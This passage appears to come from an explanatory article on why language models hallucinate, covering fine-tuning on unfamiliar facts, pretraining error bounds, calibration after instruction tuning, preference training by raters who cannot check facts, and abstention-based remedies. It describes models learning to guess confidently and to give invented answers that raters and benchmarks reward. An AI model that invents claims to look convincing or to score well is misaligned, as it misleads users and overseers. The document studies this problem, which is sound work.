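| DPO, more accurate biographies from memory preferred to less accurate ones | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to those from memory | 23.5 | 34.9 |

More accurate demonstrations produced a less accurate model. The difference was small after SFT but large after DPO. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved documents contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training encouraged it to imitate a well-researched biography without the knowledge to get the details right.

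### Errors that begin in pretraining

The biographies also show that SFT is not the only cause of false claims. The base model already made 22 per biography, and neither version of SFT changed that number by more than two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the problem begins in pretraining, even when every training text is true.

They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Suppose a classifier sees an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and calls a statement true if the base model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

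$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of true statements. The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated and should be small after pretraining.

A statement of a person's birthday can name any of 365 dates, of which one is correct and 364 are wrong. If the birthday never appears in the training text, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false and is wrong half the time. With δ at zero, the formula gives the model a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

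Facts that appear only once are almost as hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly.

They also explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On the earlier 100 questions, a model that abstains on the 40 it doesn't know scores 60, while one that guesses on those 40 and is right one time in ten scores 64. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore favour models that guess.

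Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model lacks some facts and why developers keep models that guess, while Schulman explains how SFT can teach a model to guess when it could have abstained. The forgetting experiments show that SFT can also damage knowledge the model already had.

Together they help explain why correctness varies so much between prompts. Suppose the model retrieves the right fact with probability $k$ and, when it fails to, gives a wrong answer with probability $a$ and abstains the rest of the time. It is then wrong $(1-k)\,a$ of the time. For the capital of France, $k$ might be 0.99, so it is wrong at most 1% of the time. For the founder of an obscure company, $k$ might be 0.1. If demonstrations on similar questions always sound certain, $a$ is 1 and the model is wrong 90% of the time. If they teach it to abstain in half the cases where it fails to retrieve the fact,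 $a$ is 0.5 and it is wrong 45% of the time.

A model can also get the same fact right on one attempt and wrong on another. In the dataset used by Gekhman and colleagues, the base model's most likely answer to 23% of the questions was right with some worked examples in the prompt and wrong with others. For another 17%, the most likely answer was never right, but random sampling sometimes produced a right one.

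### Confidence after instruction tuning

Readers could allow for these errors if a model's confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests. It measured confidence both from the probabilities the model gave the options and by asking the model how likely its answer was to be right.

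They measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20 points. The table shows the results on MMLU, with the base model's figure first.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error from probabilities | Calibration error from stated confidence |
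|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

In all nine combinations of model and test, confidence rose and calibration based on probabilities got worse. Accuracy rose significantly in four combinations, including by 11.8 points for Mistral on a test of common sense, so the claim that it changed little is too strong. The calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine, but a base model has little training in answering questions about its own confidence, so its starting figures may mean little.

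Proskurina and colleagues don't report how the developers trained the instruction-tuned versions, so preference training may have caused some or all of these changes.

### Raters who can't check the facts

Preference training should reduce errors when raters notice them. In the Reddit experiments, raters could compare each summary with the original post, and preference training improved accuracy. Answers that a model gives from memory are harder to judge. Schulman noted that raters may lack the information to verify a claim, and that RLHF depends on human approval of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

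Suppose an SFT model lacks a fact and is equally likely to invent an answer or say "I don't know". Suppose also that raters prefer the invented answer 70% of the time if they don't check it and 5% of the time if they do.

| Raters who check | Preference for the invented answer | Its probability after ideal RLHF at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| 31% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Half | 37.5% | 26% |

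In this example, preference training makes the error more common if fewer than about three in ten raters check. Lin and colleagues point out that reward models' bias towards long answers can also add errors, since longer answers contain more claims.

The evidence on real models is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. AI Engineer (2026) notes that InstructGPT also hallucinated less than its base model, GPT-3. But in the comments on Goldberg's post, one reader pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models hallucinated less than its RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model and that the difference was small. Goldberg's argument covers only questions answered from memory, so a hallucination count that included invented details in summaries wouldn't settle whether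 it is right.

The reward model can have a knowledge mismatch too. Kang, Wallace and colleagues built two reward models on Llama 2 7B, training one on answers from GPT-3.5 and the other on Llama 2's own answers. GPT-3.5's answers included true claims that Llama 2 couldn't recognise as true, so the first reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Llama 2's own claims about unfamiliar subjects were usually wrong, so the second learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

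RL with the second reward model produced more accurate text. In biographies, 64% of the resulting model's claims were true, compared with 53% for RL with the first reward model and 47% for SFT. In summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The most accurate model avoided errors mostly by giving less detail about unfamiliar subjects.

### Matching training to what the model knows

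The most direct remedies are to filter out demonstrations that contain unknown facts, or to stop training before the model learns them. Gekhman and colleagues found that both worked for short questions. Long answers are harder to filter because they can mix known and unknown facts, and early stopping is harder with a varied dataset because the best stopping point may differ between tasks.

In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues used a model to pick out the instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. For these, they replaced the human demonstrations with answers the base model gave when prompted with similar human examples. They kept the human demonstrations for other requests, such as stories. This method avoids having to identify each fact the base model does not know.

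They then added DPO pairs in which the preferred answer had the largest share of correct claims, according to an automatic checker with access to documents. They discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. On Llama 2 70B, the whole procedure raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over standard SFT and DPO, and its answers won 51.2% of comparisons on general instructions. The gain depends on a reliable checker, and SFT can still copy errors in the base model's own answers.

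Developers can also keep the questions about unknown facts and change the answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the model trained with the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

| Out of 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
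|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The new labels removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. Accuracy on the answered questions also stopped declining with longer training, and was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

RL can teach the same behaviour if the reward for abstaining lies between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess could only help. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain. With those rewards, answering pays only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

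$$2p-3(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\quad p>0.6$$

A harsher penalty for errors raises the confidence the model needs before it answers, so it withholds more answers that it knows. RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never produces it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase through SFT first. RL can correct the effects of training on corrupted reasoning examples when the model still finds correct solutions, but practising reasoning won't teach it an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday.

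Whether developers adopt these methods may depend on how they score the results. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, the abstaining model trained by Gekhman and colleagues scores 36.3%, below the ordinary model's 43.0%. If a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, the abstaining model scores about +5 per 100 questions and the ordinary one about −85.
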